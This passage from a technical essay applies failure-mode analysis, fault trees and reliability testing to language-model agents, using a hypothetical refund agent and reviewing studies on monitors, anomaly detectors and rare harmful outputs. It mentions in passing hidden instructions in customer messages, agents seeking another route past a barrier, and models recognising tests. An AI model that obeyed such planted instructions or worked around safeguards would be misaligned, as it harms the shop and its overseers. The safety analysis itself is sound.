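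As with the published taxonomies, an analyst would have to rearrange the entries before using them. Brittleness and overconfidence are properties of a model, so they do not come and go from one request to the next. In the refund agent's worksheet, they would go in the cause column, next to "wrong content".

### Sorting alerts from a running system

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) applies FMEA's idea of severity to a system that was already running. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, which has published a white paper on reliability and repair for agentic systems, so they probably have a commercial interest in the approach.

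The monitors are programs that read an agent system's logs and report anything unusual as a finding. Each finding gets one of four severity levels, adapted from a military safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. People investigate the top two levels. In the experiment, software only tracked the marginal findings.

The test system was supposed to help auditors find debts that a company had failed to record. Boston and colleagues generated 120 synthetic bundles of ten documents each, such as invoices and bank statements, and planted one error in each of 100 bundles. They also ran a clean version of those 100, for 220 runs in total. The system had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents received nothing to compare.

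The monitors produced 10,453 findings. Of these, 10,210 were marginal and were tracked automatically, while 243 were critical and went to people, about a 43-fold reduction in the number to review. However, 220 of the 243 came from the test setup. Hidden files created by macOS had doubled the monitor's expected document count, so it reported missing documents on every run. The other 23 critical findings were about the system itself.

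The reduction depended on severity levels that the researchers had assigned to the monitors in advance, so a team could make it larger by labelling more monitors as marginal. There is some reason to doubt that the findings labelled marginal really were. One monitor produced 10,057 of them because the system was reading every document as an invoice, which is a serious defect in a system meant to check documents against each other.

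The monitors also could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. The system found no errors in any bundle. The study defines a failure that misses significant findings as critical, but no monitor detected these misses, so none would have reached a person.

Boston and colleagues expected variation in the monitors' output to reveal the planted errors, but it did not. They argue that large defects in how a system is put together hide smaller errors, so a team has to repair those defects first. This is plausible, but they tested only one system, with two defects that affected every run in the same way.

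They sorted by severity alone. Their full risk assessment method also scores probability and exposure, but they say those scores need information from real deployment.

### A worksheet row for the refund agent

Suppose the refund shop writes a row for one cause of wrong content and uses the medical scales for occurrence and detection:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Propose the refund that the policy allows |
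| Failure mode | Wrong content: the amount is too high |
| Cause | The model misreads the returns policy |
| Effect | The shop pays up to 50 dollars that it does not owe |
| Existing controls | The reviewing instance and the 50-dollar rule |
| Severity | 2 |
| Occurrence | 8 |
| Detection | 7 |
| Risk priority number | 112 |

The severity is low because the rule limits the loss. But Mercolli and colleagues ignore existing checks on the first pass, to avoid bias. If the shop did the same, the severity might be 5, because the model could refund an 800-dollar coat that the customer had never returned. The detection score would be 10, because the reviewing instance would be ignored too, and the row would come to 5 × 8 × 10 = 400.

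The occurrence score is based on the shop's measurement that 2% of proposals are wrong, on a scale that reaches 10 at 5%, but the 2% covers every cause of a wrong proposal and this row covers only one. The shop has no records like those for the amplifiers to divide the 2% between causes, so it would have to find out why the model made each of 200 wrong proposals a day. The model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide because, as Pan and colleagues point out, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If misreadings caused a tenth of the wrong proposals, the rate would be 0.2%, the score would be perhaps 5, and the row would come to 70.

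The detection score of 7 comes from the 10% miss rate that the shop measured on planted errors. If the reviewing instance misses most of the model's real errors, the score should be 10 and the row's risk priority number should be 160. The scale is also too coarse to help much here, because a reviewer that misses a quarter of the errors gets the same 10 as one that misses all of them.

The row could score anywhere from 70 to 400 depending on these choices, and the shop could defend each score. Measuring the model's failure rate more precisely would help with only part of the problem.

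### Multiplying ranked scores

The risk priority number also has a weakness that applies to valves as well as language models. Mercolli and colleagues question whether the three scores should be multiplied at all. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Multiplying treats it as if it were. When the occurrence score is tied to frequencies, going from 1 to 10 represents at least a 500-fold increase in frequency but raises the risk priority number only tenfold.

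The possible numbers are also unevenly spread. Three scores from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products, with none between 900 and 1,000. Very different problems can get the same number. For example, a rare catastrophe scored 10 × 2 × 5 and a frequent nuisance scored 2 × 10 × 5 both get 100.

The usual reply is that the scores only have to rank failure modes so that the team knows where to start. A score of 240 doesn't have to mean a failure mode is 48 times as bad as one that scores 5. This is a good defence when the gaps between scores are large. In the medical worksheet, the non-robust model would still rank first even if the team had overestimated any one of its scores by nearly half.

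When the gaps are small, however, the ranking itself can be wrong. Suppose that wrong delivery dates and wrong order numbers are equally severe. The refund agent gets the date wrong in 30% of requests, and 19% of these errors go unnoticed. On the medical scales, date errors score 10 for occurrence and at most 9 for detection. The agent gets the order number wrong in 6% of requests, and 25% of these errors go unnoticed. Order number errors score 10 on both scales, so they rank higher. But in 10,000 requests, 570 wrong dates would go unnoticed, compared with 150 wrong order numbers.

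The shop would not need the scores if it knew these rates. Pan and colleagues suggest estimating risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. The shop has already done this with its fault tree, and estimated losses of no more than about 20,000 dollars a year. If it doesn't know the rates, it can still use the scores to distinguish a failure mode that scores 240 from one that scores 5, but it has little reason to deal with a 112 before a 108.

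## Drawing a fault tree that contains a language model

The refund agent's worksheet row could score from 70 to 400, partly because the shop did not know the rates behind the scores. Not knowing the rates matters less for a fault tree, because its minimal cut sets depend only on how the gates connect the events.

### Where to stop

An analyst working down from the top event reaches "the model proposes a wrong refund" and has to decide whether to break that event down further. The model might have misread the policy, invented a clause or confused two customers, and the analyst could put these causes under an OR gate.

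This would add very little, although it would look more thorough. Each new cut set would consist of one of the causes plus R and G, so the same two barriers would have to fail in every case. The shop also couldn't tell which cause had occurred, because it sees only the proposal.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, stop their analysis of a self-driving car at the same point. The car has a neural network that detects objects, a tracker that follows them from one camera frame to the next, and a driving policy that decides when to brake. The tracker and the policy are ordinary software, so the researchers can work backward through them and calculate which wrong inputs would lead to a crash. They can't do this for the network, because its function is too complex to specify and nobody can inspect its logic as they would a program's. They therefore treat the sensor and the network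 as one element and estimate its error rate by testing.

In the medical fault tree, Mercolli and colleagues divide a faulty model output into only two causes, a problem with the input and a problem with the model. They add that a thorough analyst would extend the input branch to how the clinic acquired the data. That branch is worth extending because an analyst can find a corrupted file without knowing anything about the model. For the refund agent, similar input problems would be a conversation that the harness cut short or a customer message with hidden instructions.

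A reasonable stopping rule is to give a cause its own event if someone could observe or block it separately, and to leave everything else inside one event for the model. The result depends on who draws the tree. A company that trains its own models can compare versions trained on different data, so it may have reason to go a level deeper than one that rents them.

### Wording the event

A basic event for the model, like a failure mode in the worksheet, should describe what reaches the harness. "The harness receives a proposal for more than the shop owes" is therefore better than "the model misunderstands the returns policy", and it still applies if the shop switches models.

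An event in a fault tree either happens or does not, so under this wording a proposal of 41 dollars for a customer owed 40 counts as the same event as a proposal of 40 dollars for a customer owed nothing. Czarnecki and Kuwajima had a similar problem with braking, where a short interruption may be harmless and a long one fatal, and they solved it by defining several events with different thresholds. In their example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a car that has stopped 117.5 metres ahead. If the braking fails for less than 1.97 seconds in total, there is no crash. If it fails for more than 3.57 seconds, the crash could be in the highest severity class.

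The shop could do the same with "overpays by any amount" and "overpays by more than 20 dollars". The second event is part of the first, so the analyst should not add their probabilities.

Thresholds recover only some of the lost information. In the braking example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to a collision at 6 metres per second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment would cause a collision at the same speed. The total duration therefore only sets an upper limit on the crash's severity. Free text is harder to put on a scale, because a reply with the right amount and the wrong delivery date has no natural place on one. The top event helps by determining which errors count. The wrong date does not count in a tree whose top event is the shop paying a wrong refund, but it would in a tree about misleading customers.

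### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Czarnecki and Kuwajima trace these hazards to either an inadequate specification or inadequate performance, such as an object detector that misses too many obstacles. The weakness is always present, but it causes a hazard only under a triggering condition, which is a combination of circumstances that exposes it. For the object detector, this could be an unusual-looking vehicle in bad weather.

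The idea suits language models because a model can give a wrong answer without any part of it having broken. Suppose the refund agent often gets requests about late parcels wrong. The shop can draw this with an INHIBIT gate, like the one for the 50-dollar limit, with the condition that the request concerns a late parcel.

The input event needs some care. "The model is weak on late parcels" is always true, so using it would make every late parcel a failure, although the model gets some of them right. The input event should be that the model gets the request wrong, given that it concerns a late parcel. M then becomes an OR gate with branches such as these:

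- The request concerns a late parcel, and the model gets it wrong.
- The customer writes in a language that the shop has not tested, and the model gets the request wrong.
- The model gets any other request wrong.

The last branch is needed because the shop will not have found every triggering condition. The tree now divides M by the kind of request instead of by what went on inside the model. This division passes the stopping rule because the shop can see the kind of request in its logs and could send requests about late parcels to a person.

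ISO 21448 recommends methods for finding triggering conditions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies the standard to software that plans a vehicle's path, lists several, including analysing boundary values and learning from field experience. The shop could apply these two methods by testing returns on the last permitted day and reading its customers' complaints.

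Some conditions affect two events in the tree. Czarnecki and Kuwajima distinguish circumstances that affect a system's input from circumstances that determine whether its error does harm, and an obstacle in the road does both. An order's price also does both, because the model reads it and a low price keeps the refund under the 50-dollar limit. If the model makes more mistakes on cheap orders, M and G are not independent, even though the tree shows them as separate events.

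### Adding a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks are more likely to be wrong about inputs unlike those in their training data, so engineers sometimes add a monitor, a second network that raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) uses fault trees to work out how a monitor affects a car's emergency braking. The car brakes if the object detector finds an obstacle or the monitor raises an alarm. If either network misses its deadline, the car discards that network's result.

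| Top event | Object detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake for an obstacle | The object detector misses the obstacle or finishes too late | The object detector misses the obstacle or finishes too late, AND the monitor raises no alarm in time |
| The car brakes when there is no obstacle | The object detector reports an obstacle that is not there | The object detector reports an obstacle that is not there, OR the monitor raises an alarm |

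The monitor removes the single faults that could prevent the car from braking, because two networks now have to fail together. But it can also make the car brake unnecessarily, even when it correctly flags an unfamiliar image, such as one of an empty road in heavy rain. Both networks share a processor, so running the monitor can delay the object detector.

The researchers tested the design in simulated city driving, with heavy rain as the unfamiliar input. Their risk score was three times the probability of missed braking plus the probability of unnecessary braking. At four images a second, the best design without a monitor scored 0.6337 and the best with one scored 0.2104. Most of the remaining risk came from unnecessary braking. The paper reports a risk reduction of 42.3%, which matches the difference between the two scores, but the reduction is about 67% of the original risk.

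There are reasons to doubt both figures. In the printed formulas for the system without a monitor, a late object detector counts as missed braking even on a clear road. In the formulas for the system with a monitor, a late detector counts only when there is an obstacle. If the researchers used these formulas to calculate the scores, they exaggerated the improvement. Eight of the ten rain levels in their dataset also counted as unfamiliar, a much higher share than most drivers would meet.

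Yuhas and Easwaran state three independence assumptions:

- The results for one image do not depend on the results for earlier images.
- Whether the monitor misses its deadline does not depend on what it would have detected.
- If neither network misses its deadline, their results are independent of each other.

They do not assume that the two networks miss deadlines independently, because the networks share a processor. They also admit that the first assumption is unrealistic, since earlier braking changes what the camera sees next and the weather hardly changes between two images.

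They justify the third assumption by training the two networks separately. But a monitor is meant to raise alarms on the images that the object detector gets wrong. If the results were independent, alarms would be no more common on those images than on the others. The assumption could therefore understate the monitor's benefit. It could also overstate the benefit, because the researchers tuned the monitor to respond to rain, and the monitor might not raise an alarm for a strange vehicle on a dry day.

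If the refund shop added a monitor that refused unfamiliar requests, the tree for wrong refunds would show only the benefit. To see the harm, the shop would need a second tree whose top event is refusing a refund it owes.

### Building the tree from the architecture

Fault trees are slow to draw by hand, and a design change can make them out of date. HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) is software that builds them from a model of the system. In *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues explain that an engineer first annotates each component with rules about how its output can go wrong. The standard classes of failure are omission (no output), commission (an output when there should be none) and malfunction (an output with, for example, the wrong value or timing). A rule for a valve might be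 that no fluid comes out if none goes in or if the valve is stuck closed.

The software then starts from the system's output and works backward. It replaces each wrong input with the rule for the component that supplied it, until only faults inside components are left. Here are rules of this kind for the refund agent, with two sorts of wrong value:

| Component | Wrong output | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
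| Database | Wrong order | D |
| Proposing model | Proposal based on the wrong order | The wrong order arrives |
| Proposing model | Wrong amount for the order | M |
| Reviewing instance | Approval of a proposal based on the wrong order | Such a proposal arrives |
| Reviewing instance | Approval of a wrong amount | A wrong amount arrives AND R |
| 50-dollar rule | Payment based on the wrong order | Such an approval arrives |
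| 50-dollar rule | Payment of a wrong amount | Such an approval arrives AND G |

Either kind of wrong payment causes the top event. Working backward from both gives (M AND R AND G) OR D, the same tree the shop drew by hand. If the shop removed the reviewing instance, it could delete two rows and run the software again.

The rules for a valve do not depend on the plant around it, so engineers can store them in a library and reuse them with small changes. The rules for a language model are harder to reuse because they depend on the prompt and the task. They are also harder to write because the same omission in the input can lead to a correct reply or a wrong value. If the database returns nothing, for example, one model might report that it cannot find the order and another might invent one.

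*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of failure logic to a system in which three language models each read a web page and list a chemical's official hazard codes. The system keeps the codes that a majority report. The researchers wrote by hand the logic that the system fails if at least two models fail or if the voting software fails. Failure of the voting software is therefore a minimal cut set on its own, however many models the system has. A k/N gate, which requires at least k of its N inputs (*Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2023), can represent the two-out-of-three part.

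The vote corrected 36 of the 37 single-model failures. In the remaining case, a server error had removed one model's answer, so the other two had to agree, and one of them left out a code. The researchers' logic did not include this fallback, although it was part of their harness. They suggest including it by using HiP-HOPS-LLM, a tool that can derive the logic from the code of an agent workflow.

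The refund shop should check what its harness does when the reviewing instance does not answer. If the harness pays without a review, the tree lacks a cut set consisting of a wrong proposal, a missing review and an amount under 50 dollars.

### Agents that take many steps

Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, asks the customer a question, checks the policy and then proposes an amount. A fault tree cannot contain loops, so the analyst has to draw a separate event for each step at which an error could enter. Putting these events directly under an OR gate treats every error as if it caused the top event, although a later step might correct it. It is more accurate to combine each error, through an AND gate, with the event that no later step corrects it.

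*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study of the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since every run had failed, these figures do not show how often agents recover, but they suggest that failure to recover deserves its own event in the fault tree.

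The study also found errors that did not come from a model. In one group of hand-made test systems, 45% of failures ended with a crash caused by the model provider's content filter, after which the harness gave a final answer that no agent had written. A fault tree with events only for the models would miss these failures.

The order of events can matter. If the model changes the amount after the reviewing instance approves a proposal, the shop may pay an amount that nobody has reviewed. If the model changes it before the review, the reviewer sees the change. An ordinary AND gate cannot distinguish these cases, but dynamic fault trees have extra gates for this. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes two of them. A priority-AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a set order, so it could represent the approval followed by the change. A simultaneous-AND gate requires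 its inputs to occur at the same time, for example when two copies of the agent handle the same request and both pay it.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead describe the pattern over time in a single event. In their braking example, one event is the object detector missing the obstacle in at least 19 of 150 frames. The shop could use the event "the agent proposes more than three refunds for one order", since its software could count the proposals.

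Papadopoulos and colleagues also describe state/event fault trees, which separate a lasting state, such as "the request is open", from an instantaneous event, such as a payment. But the number of states in these trees can grow exponentially. An agent's full state includes its whole conversation, so the analyst would have to use a few states that the harness records, such as open, approved and paid. None of these additions deals well with an agent that looks for another route after a barrier stops it.

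### Trees for whole-society scenarios

Some fault trees cover harm that AI could do to a society. Barrett and Baum drew one in 2017 for a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilising a democratic election. Its branches are AI generating convincing fakes AND human oversight failing to detect them OR AI delivering them to persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplifying them.

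The grouping of these branches is unclear. If AND takes precedence over OR, as is usual in logic, amplification alone would destabilise the election, even with no fakes to amplify. The intended meaning is more likely that the campaign needs convincing fakes, a failure to detect them, and either targeted delivery or amplification. Even then, voters could see the fakes and not believe them, so the tree needs at least one more event.

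Drawing the tree is useful because it exposes gaps like these. It can also show two people who disagree about the danger whether they disagree about the quality of the fakes, their detection or their effect on voters. But while the shop can count how many of the refund agent's 10,000 daily requests go wrong, "human oversight fails to detect the fakes" has no obvious unit to count. A top event also needs a criterion that somebody could check, and "destabilises" has none. Touzet and colleagues offer the tree only as an example of how to apply the method, and the cut sets from such a tree are best read as steps in an argument.

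## Measuring how often a model fails

The shop's fault tree gives a probability of 0.02 for M, the event that the model proposes a wrong refund. The shop can't look this probability up in a handbook, so it has to measure it.

### Failures per request

A failure rate per hour suits a component that can fail just by being in service, like the burst disk on the Space Shuttle. A language model does nothing between requests, and its weights don't wear out, so a failure rate per request suits it better. At 10,000 requests a day, an M of 0.02 means about 8 wrong proposals an hour. If traffic doubles, the model will make about 17 an hour, although it still gets 2% of requests wrong.

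The relief valve had the same problem, and the solution there was a probability of failure on demand. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, treat a language model in this way too. They define its reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. If each task fails independently with probability θ, the probability of N tasks without a failure is

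R(N) = (1 − θ)^N.

With θ = 0.02, the refund agent has an 82% chance of getting ten proposals in a row right and a 13% chance of getting a hundred right.

The analyst has to decide what counts as one demand. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count a whole task, which may take several prompts. For the refund agent, a demand should run from the customer's first message to the proposal. If the shop counted messages instead, and an average conversation had five, the same 200 daily errors would give a rate of 0.004.

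Time matters again for an agent that works for hours without a break, because a longer run gives it more chances to go wrong. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring such systems' exposure in task-hours or tool calls.

### One model, two rates

A change in the operational profile, the mix of requests, can change M a great deal. In this invented example, the refund agent gets 21% of late-parcel requests wrong and 1% of all others.

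| Kind of request | Wrong proposals | Share in a normal week | Share during a postal strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 21% | 5% | 25% |
| Anything else | 1% | 95% | 75% |
| **All requests** | | **M = 2%** | **M = 6%** |

The strike triples M although the model has not changed. If R and G stay the same, the shop will pay about three wrong refunds a day instead of one.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a real example with two reading tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of the questions on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice questions for high-school students. It would fail on about 13% of requests if 10% of them were like RACE-H and the rest like BoolQ, and on about 41% if 90% were like RACE-H. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so its failure rate would rise less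 between the same two mixes, from about 11% to about 15%.

The 55.2% may be a mistake. It would put GPT-4o last of the four models on RACE-H, since the other three scored at least 82%, but the researchers describe their charts as showing it second. The comparison between the two models depends on this figure being right, but the effect of the mix does not.

A shop that knows its error rate for each kind of request can recalculate M for a new mix without testing again. It still has to know the mix. Tunctürk and colleagues describe a way to estimate it from a usage log. If m of M_log logged requests are of one kind, that kind's share lies between

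m / (M_log + s) and (m + s) / (M_log + s),

where s is a small number that sets how much weight the analyst's prior opinion gets. With s = 2 and a log of 100 requests, 5 of them about late parcels, the share is between 4.9% and 6.9%, and M is between 2.0% and 2.4%. With 10,000 logged requests the range almost disappears. The formula covers uncertainty about past use only, so it would not have predicted the strike.

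The harness also affects the rate. If the prompt omits the returns policy, or the database tool cuts off long orders, the same model will make more mistakes. According to Pan and colleagues, measurements must support a reliability claim for the exact configuration in use. The shop should therefore record that configuration and the definition of a wrong refund its staff used next to the 0.02.

### How many tests it takes

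Common failures are easy to measure. If staff check 1,000 randomly chosen proposals and find 20 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for M is roughly 1.3% to 3.1%.

Rare failures are much more expensive. Suppose the shop tests the whole system on n independent requests and finds no wrong refunds. If the true probability is p, a clean result like this has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

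(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If p were higher than 3/n, the shop would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. To support a claim of 0.0001, which is the product of M, R and G in the fault tree, the shop needs about 30,000 tests with no failures.

The 30,000 requests are only three days of traffic, but somebody has to work out what each customer was owed. At five minutes a request, this takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The shop would also probably fail the test even if its estimate of 0.0001 were correct, because it should expect three failures in 30,000 requests and has only a 5% chance of none. For a 90% chance of no failures, the true rate would have to be about 0.0000035.

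Passing the test would not be strong evidence of reliability either. In the simplest Bayesian model that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe, an assessor starts by considering every failure rate equally plausible. After n clean tests, the assessor should give a probability of (n + 1) / (2n + 1) that the next n requests will also be clean. After three clean days, the probability that the next three will also be clean is therefore only about one half.

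This limit also applies to ordinary software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that testing cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that the most critical systems need. A typical target is one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

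The refund shop's target is far less demanding. The probabilities in its fault tree, M, R and G, are all between 0.02 and 0.1, so the shop can estimate them separately from much smaller samples and multiply them, provided it knows how the failures depend on each other. R takes the most work to measure, because measuring it on the model's own mistakes means checking about 10,000 requests to find 200 wrong proposals.

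### HIP-LLM

A shop with many kinds of request may have only a few tests of each. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models) for assessors who want to combine scattered test results with what they already believe about a model. It is a Bayesian method, so it starts from a prior distribution, which states how plausible each failure rate seems before testing, and updates this with the results. It works as follows:

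1. The assessor divides the requests into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains.
2. The assessor tests the model on each subdomain and counts the correct answers.
3. Subdomains of the same domain share a prior, so results in one of them shift the estimates for the others. A subdomain with few tests borrows the most. Results in one domain do not affect another.
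4. The assessor specifies a range for each of the prior's four parameters instead of a single value. The software repeats the calculation for many priors within these ranges.
5. The software weights each subdomain and domain by its share in the operational profile, and reports the lowest and highest results.

The researchers illustrate the fourth step with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 flips. One prior gives an average estimate of 0.36 for the probability of heads. A set of priors that favour heads or tails to different degrees gives a range, which the paper prints as 0.31 to 0.38, but the formula gives 0.29 to 0.43. After 1,000 flips, the choice among these priors would hardly matter.

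Tunctürk and colleagues' study of hazard codes shows the effect of sharing a prior. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both made no errors in 20 runs on substances with a single code. The upper estimate of the failure probability on these substances was 0.076 for GPT-5-mini but 0.137 for Qwen, because Qwen had failed on 30 of 70 runs with the harder substances. The higher estimate seems reasonable if the same weakness affects both groups of substances, but the 20 runs can't confirm that it does.

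Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on simulated data with a known overall success rate of 0.586. With 1,900 tests in total and the correct operational profile, its central estimates ranged from 0.574 to 0.582. A simple Bayesian model with one prior and no sharing of information gave 0.578, so HIP-LLM was no more accurate, but it did show how much the estimate depended on the prior. Using the wrong profile increased the simple model's error from 0.008 to 0.013.

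The printed results for larger samples contain an error. In two of the three scenarios, all of HIP-LLM's median estimates are below the lower end of its 90% interval, which is impossible. I would therefore not rely on them as evidence that the method is accurate.

HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks are independent and that each one starts in a fresh session. The refund agent meets these assumptions if every customer starts a new conversation, but not if the model keeps notes about earlier customers. The researchers say the method should not be extended to agents whose tasks depend on each other through memory or tools. They simulated the operational profiles from the sizes of benchmark datasets. The user has to define what counts as a failure.

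### Repeated runs of the same request

The 3/n rule applies to independent tests, and running one request ten times does not provide ten of them. In Tunctürk and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs. If those runs had been independent, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 3%. But they covered only nine substances, and nine error-free tests give an upper bound of about 28%. When the researchers recalculated by substance, the upper end of their range for GPT-5-mini rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

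In the same study, Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances, each of which it got wrong all ten times. All seven of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures came from one substance, which it sometimes got right. Both models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in choosing tokens, so they may be more consistent than models in ordinary use.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 257 programming tasks. It solved 47.1% on one attempt and 49.4% when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. With an independent 47.1% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 85% within three attempts. Most failures therefore seem to depend on the task, and retrying would not fix them.

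An average failure rate doesn't show whether the same requests fail every time or all requests fail occasionally, so Pan and colleagues recommend also reporting "all-of-k" results, the share of tasks a system gets right on all k runs. If M is 0.02 and k is ten, the all-of-k result is 98% when the same 2% of requests always fail, but about 82% when every request has an independent 2% chance of failing on each run.

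Consistency measures need careful checking too. Four readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calculated outcome consistency. A later version corrects it, so anyone citing the paper's consistency figures should check which version they come from.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Some researchers have tried to estimate the probability of rare failures without running enough tests to observe them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, and a "failure" meant that the model ranked one chosen token highest. Wu and Hilton first measured the failure probabilities, which ranged from one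 in a billion to one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion strings per source. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. The lowest measured probabilities are rough, because a one-in-a-billion failure occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion strings.

Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which failures are more common, then weights the results to correct for the change. The refund shop could do a simple version of this by making late parcels 50% of its tests instead of 5%. Each error on a late parcel would then count as 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 errors, and each error on another request as 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. In their version, Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which measure how each input token affects the output, to find strings that make the chosen token more likely.

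Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a model fails even if the tester has found no failing input. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it chose a token. Their main version splits each set of activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token the tester is looking for. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

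Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find a failing input, and the methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of zero has no finite score. The estimates were therefore adjusted with a formula fitted to known true probabilities.

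Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a real tester would not know the true probabilities. They propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it. Their estimator breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the software keeps the sets of activations closest to producing the chosen token, makes varied copies of them and continues. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step.

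When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this estimator beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton's activation method could do better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tends to overestimate.

These methods are far from ready for use on the refund agent. They need access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model usually lacks. They were also tested on single-token failures, which Wu and Hilton call unrealistic because the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions.

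Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic. They start from the fact that a request which gets a safe answer today may have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the fraction that score above a threshold ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to higher scores. To forecast the riskiest of 90,000 requests from a test of 900, they use the line to find the score that only one request in 90,000 should exceed.

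In one experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 requests, based on 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

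Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a keyword. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the keyword would appear in more than half of the answers to the riskiest request.

The refund shop could use this method, which requires only repeated answers to the same requests. Staff would work out the correct refund for 1,000 requests, and software could then run each request 100 times and check the answers against the correct amount. Staff would do the same work as for 1,000 ordinary tests, but the shop would also learn which requests the model usually but not always gets right. However, Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and they assumed that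 the requests the model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test requests.

### Updates and drift

Pan and colleagues say that evidence about reliability expires when the model, the tools or the documents it uses change, and that the team must retest the affected parts. Identifying those parts is difficult. A new database field affects one tool, but a new model version could affect every answer.

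The shop might not notice a new version. Tunctürk and colleagues requested two of their models by general names, "gpt-5-mini" and "gemini-2.5-flash", rather than by dated versions. If the providers changed what those names refer to, someone repeating the experiment would be testing different models. The shop can avoid unnoticed changes by using a fixed version, if its provider offers one, until the provider withdraws it.

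Monitoring works well for common failures. If staff check 500 random proposals a week, they will find about 10 wrong ones when M is 0.02 and about 20 if M doubles, which is usually enough to notice. But if the rate of wrong refunds doubled from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the expected number in the weekly sample would rise only from 0.05 to 0.1. After an update, the 30,000 clean tests no longer establish the 0.0001 rate.

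The shop could use some of the old evidence as a prior in a method like HIP-LLM. That is reasonable if the new version behaves much like the old one, but the shop cannot learn this from the old tests.

### Models that recognise a test

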